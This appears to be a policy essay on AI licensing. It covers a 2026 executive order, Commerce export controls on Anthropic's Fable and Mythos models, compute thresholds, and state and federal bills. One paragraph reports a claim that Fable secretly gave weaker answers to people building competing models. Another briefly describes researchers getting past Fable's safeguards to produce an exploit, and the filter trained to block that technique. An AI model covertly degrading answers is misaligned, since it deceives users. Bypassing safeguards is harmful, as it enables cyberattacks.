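The government had already come close to licensing frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks had secured this limit to prevent regulatory capture by the biggest developers.

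Ng wrote in The Batch that the White House AI order was "a close call" but a "reasonable compromise". He accepted that attackers might exploit AI-discovered flaws before defenders could fix them, and he supported voluntary sharing of models with the government. As an example of bad regulation, he cited states that require hundreds of hours of training for a license to braid hair, mainly to prevent small risks such as lice. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favored incumbents.

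On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

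The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing export regulation also lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considered this use of both powers novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

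An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic gave a different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable, not Mythos, to identify software flaws and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce the exploit. If this account is right, the danger was slight, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

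On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for future models and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick's letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quoted for Reuters, "reserves the right" to bring the requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

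### Licensing without published rules

Ball described the result as an informal licensing system. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he compared it unfavorably with drug regulation. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law, must explain its decision in writing and faces appeals, but Anthropic had none of these protections. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gave him a stake, but Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 in July and had finished its voluntary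 framework in August without publishing it. He warned that officials could secretly favor a company in which the president's family had invested.

Anthropic, the company immediately harmed, was one of the strongest incumbents, which Ng's argument would not lead you to expect. But its recovery suggests he was right about costs. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch. Afterward, it promised a team to monitor reported bypasses around the clock, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for the government's own tests. Few start-ups could offer as much. When the rules are unpublished, a company also benefits from having people in Washington who can find out what officials want.

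The episode is a limited test of the kind of licensing proposed in 2023, because it involved an export license for two closed models. Anthropic did not need permission to train a model, and no open-weight developer had to apply for anything. If a similar requirement had covered an open-weight model before release, the developer might have been unable to publish the weights, since anyone abroad could download them. After release, the developer could not have shut off access to the weights.

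### Ng's response and the demand for open models

In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng opposed the government's export controls but thought Anthropic had helped bring them on itself with "fear-based marketing". He also objected that the company had restricted the use of Fable to build competing language models, at first by secretly weakening its answers to people doing such research. He saw this as using safety arguments to hinder competitors.

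But he accepted some of Fable's other restrictions, including those on hacking and bioweapons, as "well justified on safety grounds". This is a notable concession from someone who had compared AI models to electric motors, because Anthropic built these limits into a general-purpose service, regardless of the application. It did not contradict his opposition to licensing, since he was endorsing a company's own choice and not a legal requirement. However, he did not explain how the developer of an equally capable open-weight model could keep such restrictions in place.

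Ng expected the shutdown to push governments and businesses toward open models that nobody could take away from them. Some European lawmakers did call Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. In July, Axios listed regulatory uncertainty, cost and companies' wish for more control among the reasons for growing interest in open-weight models. Demand for K3 was so strong that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after introducing it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 was also cheap and very capable, so it is hard to say how much of that demand came from the shutdown. But restricting closed American models seems, if anything, to have helped their open competitors, whereas Ng feared that requiring a license to develop AI would hurt them.

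## Whether a compute threshold would spare small and open developers

Supporters of licensing answer Ng's worry about newcomers by proposing to require a license only for the largest training runs. Altman had suggested such a threshold in his Senate testimony, and in Taipei in September 2023 he said OpenAI had called for regulation "but only of the most powerful systems", according to Insurance Journal. One of his examples was a model with 10,000 times the power of GPT-4. If he meant training compute, and outside estimates of roughly 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 are right, that model would use about 2 × 10^29, some 2,000 times the 10^26 that American lawmakers later favored. He was probably speaking loosely, but Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 itself in their licensing outline earlier that month.

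After Ng's interview, Altman told an audience at Cambridge University that he respected Ng but "respectfully" disagreed, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*. On 16 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, Altman said that AI at the time did not need heavy regulation and that he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models, as Mollman (2023) reported in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*. He thought the world might want collective supervision once a model could match the output of a whole company, and later of a whole country.

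Elon Musk answered Ng more bluntly, SiliconANGLE reported. "Giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars are the risk," he wrote, not a start-up in a garage. His remark comes closer than Altman's to naming something a regulator could measure, the cost of a cluster, and few start-ups can spend billions on one.

### How compute-gated licensing would work

A regime built on these proposals would run roughly as follows:

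1. The developer estimates the compute for a planned training run. It can do this in advance because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer applies for a license. If not, it goes ahead without asking anyone.
3. The developer, the regulator or an independent evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities.
4. The regulator grants the license, refuses it or attaches conditions.
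5. The regulator watches for problems after release and can revoke the license.

What a regulator could evaluate depends on whether the license covers training or only release. A regulator could rely on test results when licensing a release, but would have to judge the developer's plans and security when licensing a training run, because there would be no model to test yet.

The estimate in step 1 usually comes from a rule of thumb: compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the model. The first, second and fourth rows of the table are illustrative, and the third is Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024.

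| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The 70-billion-parameter model uses about a sixteenth of 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a good AI chip of 2023. That requires very large resources, so Altman and Musk are right that a license requirement set at that level would not affect start-ups.

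Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the choice of threshold matters to open developers. Its training compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer, but doesn't require a license. If it did, Meta would have needed permission to publish the weights, possibly on conditions that no open-weight developer can meet, such as being able to recall the model.

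Meta develops open models and is one of the largest companies in the world, so a threshold that spares small developers would not necessarily spare open ones. A high threshold would protect small developers as long as training at that scale stays expensive, but it would protect open developers only while their models stay behind the frontier. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a start-up that modifies a large open model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, a company that spent a few thousand dollars on its own training could exceed the threshold.

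### How a fixed threshold erodes

A compute threshold is based on how much compute a developer used to train a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Its central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale fell sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations would require 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. After about a year and a half, the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table would be enough to reach it.

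The estimate is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much extra compute helps when the algorithms stay the same, and they had suitable data for only three families of Llama models. These families implied that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 4, 5 or 20 each year, and the full range ran from no reduction to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest figure. But even a fourfold yearly reduction would cut the compute needed by a factor of 16 in two years, from 10^26 to the level of the 70-billion-parameter model.

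Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the problem already exists. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter there pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. A licensing threshold of 10^26 operations might therefore have covered Anthropic's most dangerous models, but the company could have released most of the others without applying for a license.

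A regulator could lower the threshold to 10^25, but that would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was far behind the frontier by 2026. Lowering it further, to 2.8 × 10^24, as the compute needed for a 2024 capability falls would also cover the 70-billion-parameter model and the kind of developer that Altman and Musk wanted to leave alone.

Leaving the threshold fixed causes a different problem, because more models will cross it as training budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. It projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its low scenario for 2030 and 528 in its high one. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and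 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. These counts may prove too high, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If they are even roughly right, though, a fixed threshold will miss some efficient frontier models while covering a growing number of models far from the frontier.

How serious this is depends on why a model is dangerous. If the worry is that a certain level of skill lets a novice make a pathogen, that skill stays dangerous once smaller training runs can produce it, and a license on large runs only delays its spread, perhaps by a year or two. If the worry is that attackers will suddenly gain a lead over defenders who have not yet patched their systems, the newest models matter most, and the same delay is very valuable. The case for licensing based on compute is therefore much stronger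 for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least if defenders use the time.

### Moving lines, capability tests and rules based on spending

A regulator could instead use a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, set for example at a tenth of its compute. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models a year would exceed this threshold by 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. A rising threshold would keep the number of applicants manageable and exempt developers behind the frontier. But once the leaders had moved far enough ahead, other developers could build models with the same dangerous capabilities without a license.

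Changing the threshold does not help if compute stops being a good guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that this began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Such a model performs better when it has more compute for reasoning after training, which a threshold on training compute does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model.

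Ball and Ramakrishnan added that training compute is getting harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and a law has to specify whether the compute used in each case counts. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit their training records.

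OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. He meant companies to adopt these limits themselves, but a regulator could use the same measure. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs. But as Kaplan noted in his reply, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss would miss much of what made o1 better.

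In 2023, Altman preferred to test for dangerous capabilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that researchers disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. They also warned that developers might avoid looking for a dangerous ability if finding one meant being regulated. Measurement is now less of a problem for cyberattacks, because the AI Security Institute can watch a model break into a simulated network. But developers who test their own models would still have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

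Someone also has to decide which models to test, because testing every model would burden the developers that the threshold was supposed to spare. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that warrant notification and closer examination, and choosing safeguards based on the results. This is a decent answer to Ng's comparison with the horsepower of motors, because a filter can work without measuring danger as long as it does not miss too many dangerous models, though algorithmic progress makes such misses difficult to avoid.

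Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending is easier for lawmakers to follow than training methods, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. Regulating companies also lets the law address risks that no model threshold can, such as a company losing poorly guarded algorithms to a foreign government. Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on how strict the duties should be, so the same trigger could lead to a license requirement or only a reporting rule.

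A spending threshold would protect small developers better than a compute threshold, because a start-up would not lose its exemption by training a model efficiently. But it would also exempt a start-up that built a dangerous model on a small budget, and it would not exempt a large open developer such as Meta, which would exceed any spending threshold.

### What lawmakers have done with thresholds

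American policymakers adopted the threshold but mostly left out the license. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results, but it did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which, as Kumar and Manning note, also used 10^26 operations to define "controlled models". The framework required a license to export a controlled model's weights, but not to train or release the model domestically, and it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

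California's 2024 bill SB 1047 also began with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics complained that it would cover ordinary models as compute got cheaper, so the bill's sponsors added a requirement that the compute used for training had cost at least $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the final bill's two main requirements were that developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill allowed the state to sue developers afterward but did not require them to get a license.

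Ng opposed SB 1047 anyway, because it regulated the technology instead of its applications. His opposition suggests that no exemption for small developers would have persuaded him to accept licensing, since this bill had a generous one and required less than a license. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in high-risk settings. The second objection is close to Ng's, but the first would support regulating small developers too, which Ng would have objected to even more.

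Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about their models and report serious safety incidents, so a post on X defending Anthropic's record, archived by The Code, went slightly too far in describing smaller companies as completely exempt. SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but not to get permission. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry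 practice had become law.

Federal proposals went further in 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, asked Congress to let the government block dangerous deployments. It combined two of the repairs, covering only models above 10^25 operations whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The lower compute threshold covers the efficient models that a 10^26 threshold would miss, and the size test exempts start-ups.

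In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. Much of the public argument about it came in October, after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that critics called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made models much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for the evaluators who check them. This licensing would apply to evaluators, not AI developers.

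Sacks made the opposite objection to the same draft. He wrote that a threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right about a threshold based on compute alone, because the number of models above it is growing quickly. Adding a size test like the one in Anthropic's June proposal would address most of his complaint.

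Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting their own bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

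A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement because the developer can go ahead until the government says no, so a slow regulator doesn't delay the developer. The difference is smaller if the law also requires tests before release, since the developer then has to wait for the results.

### Amodei's November 2026 principles

Amodei's latest proposals come closest to a license. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out five principles for federal legislation. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. The other two principles would slow the use of AI to improve AI and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

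The government would also be able to block releases, internal use and even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wanted "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He did not ask for a rule requiring approval for every model. But a company that must submit to tests, and knows that the government can stop it at any stage, will often wait for a signal to proceed, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June. Lifland (2026) supported the blocking power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of assessing risk was so immature.

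These duties apply to "frontier AI models" and "all frontier AI companies", so whether they would spare small developers depends on how Congress defined those terms. The Anthropic post that The Code archived described the company's preferred approach as slowing the very best models while leaving those catching up unconstrained. Such a law would favor challengers over incumbents, the reverse of what Ng predicted. However, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed in most areas. A start-up exempt under federal law could therefore still face a lower threshold in California or New York.
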